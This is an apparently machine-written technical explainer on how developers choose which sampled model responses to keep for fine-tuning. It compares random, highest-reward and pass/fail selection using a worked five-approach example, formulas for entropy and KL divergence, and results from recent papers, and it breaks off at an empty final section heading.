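# Which sampled responses to keep for fine-tuning: random, highest-reward and diverse selection compared

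## What is decided between sampling responses and fine-tuning on them?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses to any prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, developers change that distribution by adjusting the model's weights to make example responses to a set of prompts more probable. The examples can come from human writers or from a language model, either the one in training or a stronger "teacher". Sampling responses costs less than paying people to write them, so developers often sample more than they mean to use and discard the rest. Which responses they keep determines what the fine-tuned model learns to produce.

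### From prompts to training data

Developers start with a list of prompts and sample n responses to each, which form that prompt's candidate pool. Pool sizes vary widely. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, drew four candidates per query. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 per mathematics problem, and *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) drew 192 per problem on a synthetic counting task.

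Temperature, a sampler setting written as T, affects which responses are in the pool before anyone judges them. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A T below 1 concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, and a T above 1 spreads it more evenly across tokens. When T is 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

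Developers then judge each candidate with a verifier or a reward model. A verifier returns pass or fail. Chaudhry's is a program that compares the final answer with the known correct one, and for code the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. A reward model returns a number. It is a neural network trained on pairs of responses to predict which response people preferred, and it can score responses to prompts that have no checkable answer. Reward models make mistakes, and the one in *RAFT*, by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), picked the preferred response in about 75% of validation pairs.

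After sampling, a selection rule determines which responses are used for supervised fine-tuning. Random selection ignores content, so on average each way of answering makes up the same share of the kept responses as of the original pool. Reward-based selection keeps the responses that pass a verifier or that a reward model rates highest. At the extreme, it keeps only the top scorer of n responses (best-of-n). Diverse selection favours responses unlike those already kept.

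The rule for choosing which responses to keep also determines how much each prompt contributes to the training data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a toy example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives every prompt one training example, while keeping the five best overall gives one prompt two and another none. Pass/fail filters can skew the mix much further. In Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard for the base model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses, and five prompts supplied none. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, limits this imbalance by keeping at most two passing attempts per question. When more than two pass, it prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text.

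### A running example

Suppose a model has five approaches to one prompt, A to E, each a distinct way of answering rather than a rewording of another. A reward model scores each approach, and only C fails a verifier's check.

| Approach | Probability | Score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | pass |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7 | pass |
| C | 0.15 | 0.2 | fail |
| D | 0.07 | 0.9 | pass |
| E | 0.03 | 0.8 | pass |

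The two approaches that score highest, D and E, are also the two rarest, and the most common, A, ranks fourth. A pool of 16 would hold on average eight As, four Bs, two or three Cs and one D. The chance that it holds no E is 61% (0.97^16), and no rule for choosing which responses to keep can restore an approach that the sampler never drew. Temperature also changes the mix of approaches. It acts token by token, so its effect on the mix is harder to predict than if it acted on whole approaches, in which case a temperature of 0.5 would raise A's probability to 0.73 and cut E's to 0.003.

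Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For probabilities p(y) it is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The five probabilities above give 1.27 nats. The entropy would be zero if the model always used one approach, and 1.61, the maximum, if it used all five equally often. Raising e to the power 1.27 gives about 3.6, so the model is as varied as one that chooses evenly among three or four approaches. Entropy over complete texts would be higher, because each approach can be worded in many ways.

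### Why the kept responses become the target

Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the training responses. Write q for the target distribution, meaning the distribution of kept responses to a prompt, and m for the model in training. The loss then splits into two parts:

loss = −Σ q(y) log m(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ m), where KL(q ‖ m) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / m(y)].

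The first part of the loss is the entropy of the kept responses, which training cannot change. The second is the forward KL divergence from the target to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL, and a model flexible enough to reach the minimum would produce the kept responses in the same proportions as the target.

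Suppose a keep rule leaves only A and B responses, in equal numbers. The entropy of that target is 0.69 nats. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.25, so its loss is 1.04 nats. The difference of 0.35 is the forward KL, which training can remove by moving all the probability onto A and B, half on each. The other three approaches don't appear in the loss and lose their probability only because the total must stay at one. D, which the reward model scored highest, therefore disappears along with C, which was wrong.

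Ordinary fine-tuning does not use the reward scores of the responses that were kept. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's output gives every token the same positive credit. Once both are in the data, a response that scored 0.9 has no more weight than one that scored 0.6. The selection rule affects training only through how often each kind of response appears in the data. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) points out that each training example puts probability one on the token that occurred and zero on all others. Any spread in the target therefore has to come from averaging over many examples. A developer who keeps one response per prompt is relying on similar prompts to teach the model that there is more than one way to answer.

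Reverse KL swaps the two distributions in forward KL. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL to measure coverage and reverse KL to measure realism. Forward KL is large when a model gives too little probability to something in the target, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Reverse KL rises when a model produces what the target lacks. The starting model in the A-and-B case has a forward KL of only 0.35 but an infinite reverse KL, because it still produces C, D and E. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the trainer has samples from the target but not its probabilities, so fine-tuning on kept responses has to use forward KL. Reverse KL matters mainly in reinforcement learning.

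Fine-tuning on sampled responses does not necessarily preserve variety. Its forward KL objective pushes the model to cover whatever the target contains, but the target may be narrow. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* reports that entropy fell during supervised fine-tuning everywhere it was measured.

Real training runs also stop short of the minimum. Xun and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on true samples of its own rare behaviours, some as rare as one response in 100,000. The method needed about a million model calls, most of them to find examples, before it matched the target as closely as alternatives that use less compute, such as a well-chosen system prompt. This is a severe test because the model has to change a lot. Ordinary selection requires smaller changes, but training may still not reach the target.

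### Counting successes over several attempts

Entropy takes no account of whether answers are right. The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c samples that passed the unit tests. Their estimator, which they average over problems, is

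pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k).

The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets of the n samples that contain no correct response. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k instead gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. With one correct sample out of four and k = 2, this formula gives 0.44, while the estimator gives 0.5 because three of the six possible pairs include the correct sample. The estimator assumes that the n samples are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states.

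A model can solve many more problems when it gets many attempts at each. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They also found that the best temperature rises with the number of samples, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100.

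In the running example, pass@1 is 0.85 and pass@2 is 0.98. A model that answered with A every time would have a pass@k of 1 at every k and an entropy of zero, so pass@k on a single prompt can be perfect even when the model has lost all variety. The loss can show up when pass@k is averaged across prompts. If a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time, its average pass@1 is 0.4 and its average pass@10 is 0.99. If training then makes the model always right on one problem and always wrong on the other, pass@1 rises to 0.5 while pass@10 falls to 0.5. Researchers often read this pattern as a sign of diversity collapse, a fall in the variety of a model's outputs after training.

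### Where the practice came from

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is an early method for fine-tuning a language model on its own filtered responses. The researchers had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning on arithmetic, commonsense and grade-school mathematics questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle using the improved model to generate responses. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked again. The method was inspired by expert iteration, a reinforcement-learning technique in which an "apprentice" imitates a slower "expert" and then takes its place. *STaR* also shows that the filter approximates a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a correct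 answer and zero for a wrong one. Because the model decoded greedily, it made only one attempt per question without a hint in each round, so the filter decided whether to keep that attempt rather than choosing among several.

Two methods introduced in 2023 sample several responses per prompt and select among them. In reward-ranked fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues sampled K responses per prompt, fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward-model score, and repeated the process. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, proposed rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They sampled 100 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7, dropped those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. With LLaMA-7B as the sampler, this last step reduced the average number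 of correct solutions per problem from 53.3 to 5.25. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

The original RFT therefore combined a pass/fail filter with selection for coverage. Some later work called RFT does not select for coverage. Chaudhry removes only exact duplicates, and Deng and colleagues define RFT by correctness alone.

Laboratories now combine several selection rules when preparing data for a single model. For the conversational data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several candidates per prompt from another company's model, GLM-5, and used a reward model to pick the best. For GPU programs, it rejected candidates that failed to compile or gave wrong results, then kept the fastest of the rest. For software repair, it removed attempts that showed bad practices, such as editing code without running the tests. NVIDIA's next report,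 *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also describes removing reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate the data on developed, multi-step reasoning. Although this length rule doesn't score responses, it changes the fine-tuning target just as selection by a reward model does.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. The procedure draws from a distribution q using a sampler p. It requires a constant M such that q(y) is at most M·p(y) for every y, and it accepts each draw y with probability q(y) / (M·p(y)). The accepted draws follow q exactly, and each acceptance takes M draws on average. If q is the sampler's own distribution restricted to responses that pass a check, the rule is to accept every pass and reject every failure, so a pass/fail filter that keeps all passing responses is rejection sampling in the strict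 sense.

Language-model developers often use "rejection sampling" in a different sense from the statistical one. Lambert describes it as ranking the candidates with a reward model and fine-tuning on the top ones, and says it has no canonical implementation. The statistical procedure judges each draw on its own, whereas whether a response is the top scorer depends on the rest of the pool. In the running example, picking the top scorer keeps a response that uses approach A only if no response in the pool uses B, D or E.

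Published methods fall at various points between rejection sampling and best-of-N. The recommender system in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) learns from the first of eight samples to pass the verifier. This is close to statistical rejection sampling, except that sampling stops at eight, and only 1,940 of 6,000 prompts produced a response to keep. For code, *SimCT* (2026) also drew eight candidates and ran unit tests, but kept the shortest response that passed, which shifts the target distribution towards shorter responses. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses the name "Best-of-N Rejection Sampling" for a rule that takes the top-scoring candidate and discards it if it does not improve the prediction. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses "best-of-N" for a method closer to rejection sampling, in which four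 candidates each go through a set of filters.

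## What does a model learn from a random subset of its own responses?

Keeping a random subset of a candidate pool is the same as drawing fewer responses. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps four at random, those four are independent draws from the sampler, so the target distribution is the sampler's own distribution. When the sampler is the model being trained and its temperature is 1, the target is what the model already produces. On average, the model then has nothing to learn, which makes random selection a natural baseline for testing other selection rules.

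### Why the expected update is zero

Fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of each response's log-probability, meaning the direction that raises it fastest. Write m(y) for the probability of response y and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Since ∇ log m(y) equals ∇m(y) / m(y), the average gradient over the model's own responses is

Σ m(y) ∇ log m(y) = Σ ∇m(y) = ∇ Σ m(y) = ∇1 = 0.

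The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one for any weights. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for each next token. Forward KL leads to the same conclusion because it is already zero when the target equals the model.

Training on a single response still changes the model. Suppose that in the running example each approach has one adjustable number (a logit), and the model turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A response that uses E then raises E's logit by 0.97 units, and any other response lowers it by 0.03. E appears in 3% of responses, so the increases contribute 0.03 × 0.97 to the average change and the decreases contribute 0.97 × 0.03. These cancel exactly, but for a rare approach like E, this depends on a few large increases offsetting many small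 decreases.

The gradients from the sampled responses cancel only if the number of samples is unlimited, the temperature is 1, the sampler can draw every token, and the responses come from the model being trained, given the same prompt as in training. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, training can change the model.

### Finite samples and missing approaches

Suppose an approach has probability p. One response fails to use it with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so the chance that it is missing from k kept responses is

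(1 − p)^k.

E, with p = 0.03, is missing from 89% of random sets of four responses and 14% of sets of 64. The developer would have to keep 99 responses to get this below 5%. D, with p = 0.07, is missing from 75% of sets of four. Adding up the chances for all five approaches shows that a set of four leaves out 2.5 of them on average.

E's average share of the data is still 3%, because E makes up at least a quarter of any set of four that includes it. These errors can average out across prompts. A developer who keeps one response for each of 1,000 similar prompts would get about 30 Es, give or take five, and the model could learn roughly the right proportion from them. If a prompt is unlike any other in the data, the other prompts can't make up for a missing approach. Training for many passes over a small set makes this worse, because the model fits the accidental proportions more closely.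 The errors can also accumulate if the fine-tuned model generates the next round of data.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) includes a baseline close to the zero-gradient case. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, made two attempts at each of 767 software-repair tasks, sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its attempts, whether or not the attempts succeeded. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 real repair tasks, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%.

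This is weak evidence against the argument. A score near 45% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 2.8-point gain could be mostly noise. The set-up also departed from the ideal case, because the samples were finite, the agent could take at most 100 turns, and the training text included end-of-response tokens that the surrounding software had supplied. Any of these could have produced a small but real effect.

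### How temperature and truncation change the target

Developers rarely sample from a model's full distribution. They often change the temperature and also truncate, which means removing unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues' software, like most, applies the temperature before truncating.

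The effect is easiest to see if the model settles on one of the five approaches with a single token:

| Sampler settings | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.33 |

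Top-p truncation alone removes D and E, the two approaches the reward model scored highest, and keeps C, which is wrong. It selects by probability, without regard to quality. The last row has higher entropy than the original distribution even though it lacks E, so a target can be more varied by this measure and still be missing an approach the model once had.

Zhang and colleagues split the loss at a single token position into parts that correspond to these two settings. Write S for the set of tokens that survive truncation, K for the total probability that the model in training gives to S, m_S for its distribution within S, and T for the temperature used to generate the data. Then

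loss = −log K + (1 − T) · H_{1/T}(m_S) + T · KL(q ‖ m_{S,T}) + constant,

where m_{S,T} is m_S after applying temperature T, and H_{1/T} is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy defined for a ≠ 1 by H_a(p) = log(Σ p^a) / (1 − a).

The first term falls as the model moves probability onto the tokens in S. It pushes down every token outside S in proportion to that token's current probability, and the push never quite reaches zero. The second term has a negative coefficient when the temperature T is above 1, so lowering the loss spreads probability more evenly among the tokens in S, while at T below 1 it concentrates probability on fewer of them. The third term keeps the model close to its original distribution within S. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third is zero at the start of training, which is the zero-gradient case again.

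### Simple self-distillation

Zhang and colleagues at Apple used these effects to improve models at programming, with a method they call simple self-distillation. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems from the model they wanted to improve, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They discarded only obvious failures, such as empty responses, and did not run the code or compare it with reference answers.

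They tried it on six models from three families and tested them on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems published between February and May 2025. "Thinking" models in the table write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Sampling temperature | pass@1 before → after | pass@5 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 |
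| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 |

Every model improved, though the thinking models gained much less than the two Qwen instruct models. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the gains were largest on hard problems, where pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. All four Qwen models gained more at pass@5 than at pass@1, which would be unusual if training had only made each model repeat the solution it already produced most often for each problem.

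Changing the original model's temperature did not give the same improvement. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures the researchers tried, and the fine-tuned model scored 11.8 points higher than the best of these scores.

They also varied the temperatures used to generate the training data (from 0.5 to 2.0) and to sample at test time (from 0.6 to 1.5). Without truncation, scores depended mostly on the product of the two temperatures and were highest when it was near 1.2. The product matters because raising a probability to the power 1/T₁ and then to 1/T₂ is the same as raising it once to 1/(T₁T₂). Truncating the training samples raised the best score. The best run in this sweep, which used shorter training than the main experiments, sampled from the top ten tokens at temperature 2.0 and reached 49.7%.

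#### Precise and open positions

In their explanation, the researchers distinguish two kinds of token position, which they call locks and forks. At a lock, only one token is right. After "if n ==" in a program, for instance, the model usually gives the correct value most of the probability, but many wrong tokens still share a little. At a fork, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions, as when a function could begin with a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature makes wrong tokens less likely at locks, but it also makes the model take the same branch at nearly every fork. A high temperature has the opposite effects, so any single setting is a compromise.

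Truncation affects locks and forks differently, without anyone having to label them. At a lock, one or two tokens remain after truncation, and training moves almost all the probability onto them. At a fork, several remain, and a temperature above 1 makes their probabilities more even. The fine-tuned model can be sampled at a higher temperature at test time because it is less likely to produce a wrong token at a lock.

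A small simulation shows how large this effect can be. An artificial model with 16 tokens had to choose correctly at a starting point, one fork and three locks to succeed. Training on truncated samples raised the probability of the correct token at each lock from 75% to 95%. The best success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that produced it rose from 0.64 to 2.09. In a real model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers also measured less probability in the tail of unlikely tokens and more surviving alternatives when they raised the temperature.

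A further experiment tested whether the gains depended on correct code. When responses were sampled at temperature 2.0 without truncation, about 62% contained no extractable code, and many others turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on all of them still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 48.1% at pass@1 and 64.0% at pass@5. The model probably could not have learned better programming from this material, so the result supports the claim that the reshaped probabilities matter more than the content of the solutions.

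However, the theory does not fully explain that result. Without truncation, a model that fitted its training target perfectly would be identical to the original model sampled at a higher temperature, but the original model scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature in the sweep. Either the sweep did not go high enough, or some of the improvement came from the model fitting its target imperfectly, which the formula leaves out.

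#### Why the method does not preserve the distribution

Like random selection, simple self-distillation ignores correctness, but it trains the model towards a distribution that differs from its own. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero, and temperature changes the odds among the rest. The researchers attribute the gains to these changes. A developer who wants to keep a model's existing mix of approaches would have to sample at temperature 1 without truncation and keep many responses, and should then expect little or no improvement.

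Higher pass@5 also doesn't show whether rare approaches survive, because an approach the model used in one response out of a thousand could disappear without visibly changing the score.

### Unverified and verified samples compared

Later experiments give mixed results on how much a model can learn from unchecked samples. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, with and without a filter. The model did the filtering itself. It checked each answer in three ways, repeated each check up to five times, and rejected the answer if any check failed. The filtered column below shows results with eight candidate answers per question and five repetitions.

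| Test | Before | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed academic) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

In Lee and Liang's experiment, unfiltered samples helped in mathematics and science but lowered both programming scores, whereas programming scores rose in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues at Apple. The sampler settings may explain the difference. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, which narrows the target at every position, including the forks. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.6 for a closely related model. The two experiments also used different problems and different versions of the model,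 and neither isolates the cause.

Scores were better with the filter than without it on all six tests in this table, but weaker or differently balanced filters were less reliable. With four candidates per question and a single round of checks, the two programming scores fell by a combined 2.6 points, close to the 3.2-point drop without a filter.

In Light and colleagues' software-repair experiment, checking the training data made little difference. A baseline trained on unchecked data solved 47.0% of the tasks. A model trained only on its own revised solutions that passed the tests solved 46.8%, and one trained by reinforcement learning with test results as the reward solved 48.0%.

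### Samples from a different model or a different prompt

When a different model generates the responses, random selection does teach something, because the student learns to match that model's distribution. This can bring the student close to the teacher but shouldn't be expected to take it further. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) shows this with image generators, using an automatic test of whether pictures match their descriptions. The student, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scored 56.8 before training and 84.8 after training on the teacher's first attempt at each of 1,000 prompts, compared with the teacher's 85.4. Replacing those attempts with ones that had passed a check, on the same prompts, added another 5.7 points, which put the student above the teacher's single-attempt score.

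The teacher can also be the same model with more information in its prompt. A developer might add a hint, a set of instructions or a reference answer, sample a response, and then train the model to give that response without the addition. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, write the resulting target with Bayes' rule. For a prompt x and a hint c,

m(y | x, c) ∝ m(y | x) · P(c | x, y),

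where P(c | x, y) measures how well response y agrees with the hint. The target is the model's original distribution, reweighted towards responses that fit the hint. Even a random sample from it carries information that the model did not have at the original prompt, so the expected gradient is no longer zero.

### Self-generated data and forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages abilities that a model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A developer can counter this by mixing the new-task data with responses randomly sampled from the original model, m₀, on older prompts. At the start of training, these samples have no average effect because their expected gradient is zero. Their average loss is a constant plus KL(m₀ ‖ m), where m is the model being trained. Once the new data changes the model's answers to the older prompts, this loss rises, and training on the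 samples pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives evidence that holding a model's outputs steady protects its factual knowledge. The researchers taught a model synthetic facts about entities with overlapping names, then measured how far its internal representations of other facts drifted. Ordinary fine-tuning caused drift of about 11%, while self-distillation kept it near 5%. Drift was also about 5% when the new facts were attached to random identifiers unlike any other names. A penalty on changes to the weights, matched to self-distillation in strength, did not give the same protection, so the benefit apparently came from keeping the outputs steady rather than the weights.

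#### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trained a robot-control model to pick up objects, and tested both on unrelated older tasks. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning on external answers.

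The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task's prompts. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

To find out why reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two used the model's own responses and two used responses from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Lowering that probability made no clear difference, but both methods that used the model's own responses forgot little. One of them repeatedly sampled from the current model, kept the correct responses and fine-tuned on them, so low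 forgetting doesn't require a special algorithm.

A further test on the image task supports this reading. The researchers found the fully correct set of labels closest to the original model and used it for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

#### Retention against learning

Staying close to the original model can also limit how much a model learns. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT; Shenfeld et al., 2026), the model answers a prompt from a new task without seeing the reference answer. The same model, with the reference answer added to its prompt, then supplies the target probabilities for each token of the first answer. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An et al., 2026) compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, using four models and four tasks. After training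 on tool use, SDFT preserved general abilities better in three of the four models, but its average accuracy on the new tasks was lower for every model.

The most extreme case was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SDFT left its average on five general benchmarks unchanged at 66.0% but lowered its tool-use accuracy from 52.6% to 35.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised tool-use accuracy to 66.0% and lowered the general average by two points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's early attempts at unfamiliar tasks are often wrong, and that the better-informed copy's targets are unreliable when the attempt is wrong.

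Their alternative keeps the reference answer as the text and uses the informed copy only to supply probabilities at each token, so other plausible tokens keep some weight. This gave all four models their highest average accuracy on the new tasks. After tool-use training, retention was also slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. So the advantage of self-generated targets does not depend entirely on the model generating the text.

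Uemura and Suzuki offer a theory of why hints cause less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a walk through a network of steps, most routine and a few difficult. A hint includes only the difficult steps, and in their model self-distillation changes only the parameters for those steps. Fine-tuning on complete correct solutions changes the parameters for every step, including routine ones that earlier tasks also need. The proof assumes separate parameters for each step, but real networks share weights across steps. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had earlier examined whether sparse weight changes explain low forgetting under reinforcement learning. They found that the sparsity came from rounding in a low-precision number format, and that it disappeared at higher precision while performance stayed the same.

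A model fine-tuned on its own responses can still lose other skills when all the prompts are of one kind. After simple self-distillation on programming problems alone, the two 30-billion-parameter models Apple tested stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on mathematics, general programming and general knowledge. The smaller models were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell commands, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, where it often wrote a block of code instead of the numerical answer.

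## What does keeping only the responses that pass a check do?

A pass/fail filter keeps passing responses in the proportions in which the model produced them. For a single prompt, this is the smallest change to the distribution of responses, measured by KL divergence, that leaves only passing ones. Across prompts, the filter has larger side effects, because prompts the model already answers well supply most of the data. Mistakes in the check do the most damage on prompts the model rarely gets right.

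### The filtered target

Write m₀(y) for the original model's probability of response y, and let v(y) be 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails. The pass rate p is the total probability of the passing responses, Σ m₀(y) v(y). Conditioning the model's distribution on a pass gives

q\*(y) = m₀(y) v(y) / p.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls q\* the filtered model. Every passing response has its probability divided by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. In the running example, only C fails and p is 0.85:

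| Distribution | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| Filtered | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 1.00 |

A is still twice as common as B and about 17 times as common as E. The reward model's scores have no effect, so D's probability grows by the same 18% as A's even though D scored highest.

Entropy falls only because filtering removes C. The original 1.27 nats consist of 0.42 for whether a response passes, plus 0.85 × 1.00 for the spread among the four passing approaches. Filtering removes the first part and leaves the spread among A, B, D and E at 1.00. Filtering can also raise entropy when a model usually makes the same mistake. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and ten correct approaches have 0.01 each, filtering raises entropy from 0.56 nats to 2.30.

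#### The closest distribution without failures

Many other distributions also contain only passing responses, including one that always uses A. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and Dymetman single out the filtered target because it is the closest of them all to the original model. The proof is short. Let q be any distribution that contains only passing responses. For those responses m₀(y) equals p · q\*(y), so

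KL(q ‖ m₀) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p · q\*(y))] = KL(q ‖ q\*) − log p.

KL(q ‖ q\*) is never negative and is zero only when q is the filtered target, so the smallest possible distance is −log p. In the example, this is 0.16 nats, compared with 0.35 for an equal mix of A and B, 0.69 for always using A, and 2.66 for always using D.

The closest error-free distribution is 0.69 nats from the original at a pass rate of 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01, so fine-tuning has to change the model more on harder prompts.

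A model that stops short of the target can still get most of the benefit. Dymetman gives the distance to the nearest distribution in which a share μ of responses pass:

μ log (μ / p) + (1 − μ) log [(1 − μ) / (1 − p)].

Moving the example model from 85% to 95% passing takes 0.05 nats, less than a third of the distance to 100%.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples moves the model towards q\*, although Kruszewski and colleagues warn that it can overfit to a finite pool. The samples keep the original proportions, which average reward alone could not recover because a model that always used A would earn the same perfect reward as one that matched the filtered target. Training can still narrow a model whose ideal target is q\*. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the divergence that reinforcement learning minimises rather than to the target.

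### Approaches that work only some of the time

In the running example, each approach either always passes or always fails. Real approaches often succeed in some responses and fail in others. If an approach has probability m₀(i) and a pass rate of s(i), its share of the kept responses is

m₀(i) · s(i) / p.

Suppose A passed 90% of the time and D only 30%. A would go from about seven times as common as D to 21 times as common in the training data. The filter would still preserve the ratio between any two individual passing responses, but it would shift the data towards more reliable approaches. This helps if D is simply a worse method, but does harm if D is the only approach that works on harder prompts.

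Length can have the same effect, because a response with many steps has more chances to go wrong. In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) saw a shift towards short responses when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to use software tools such as weather services and databases. They had GPT-5 give each of 1,527 example conversations a score out of five, and kept the 673 that scored at least three. The kept conversations averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the team's original fine-tuning data.

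Training on only the 673 conversations that passed the quality filter cut the model's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. Training on them together with 3,689 original examples restored the variety of tool calls and raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.43 to 0.61. The filter probably explains only part of the drop, because the conversations it selected from already had at most five calls each. The experiment still shows that training on good answers can make a model stop doing something useful, and that mixing in unfiltered data can repair this.

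### How pass rates weight the prompts

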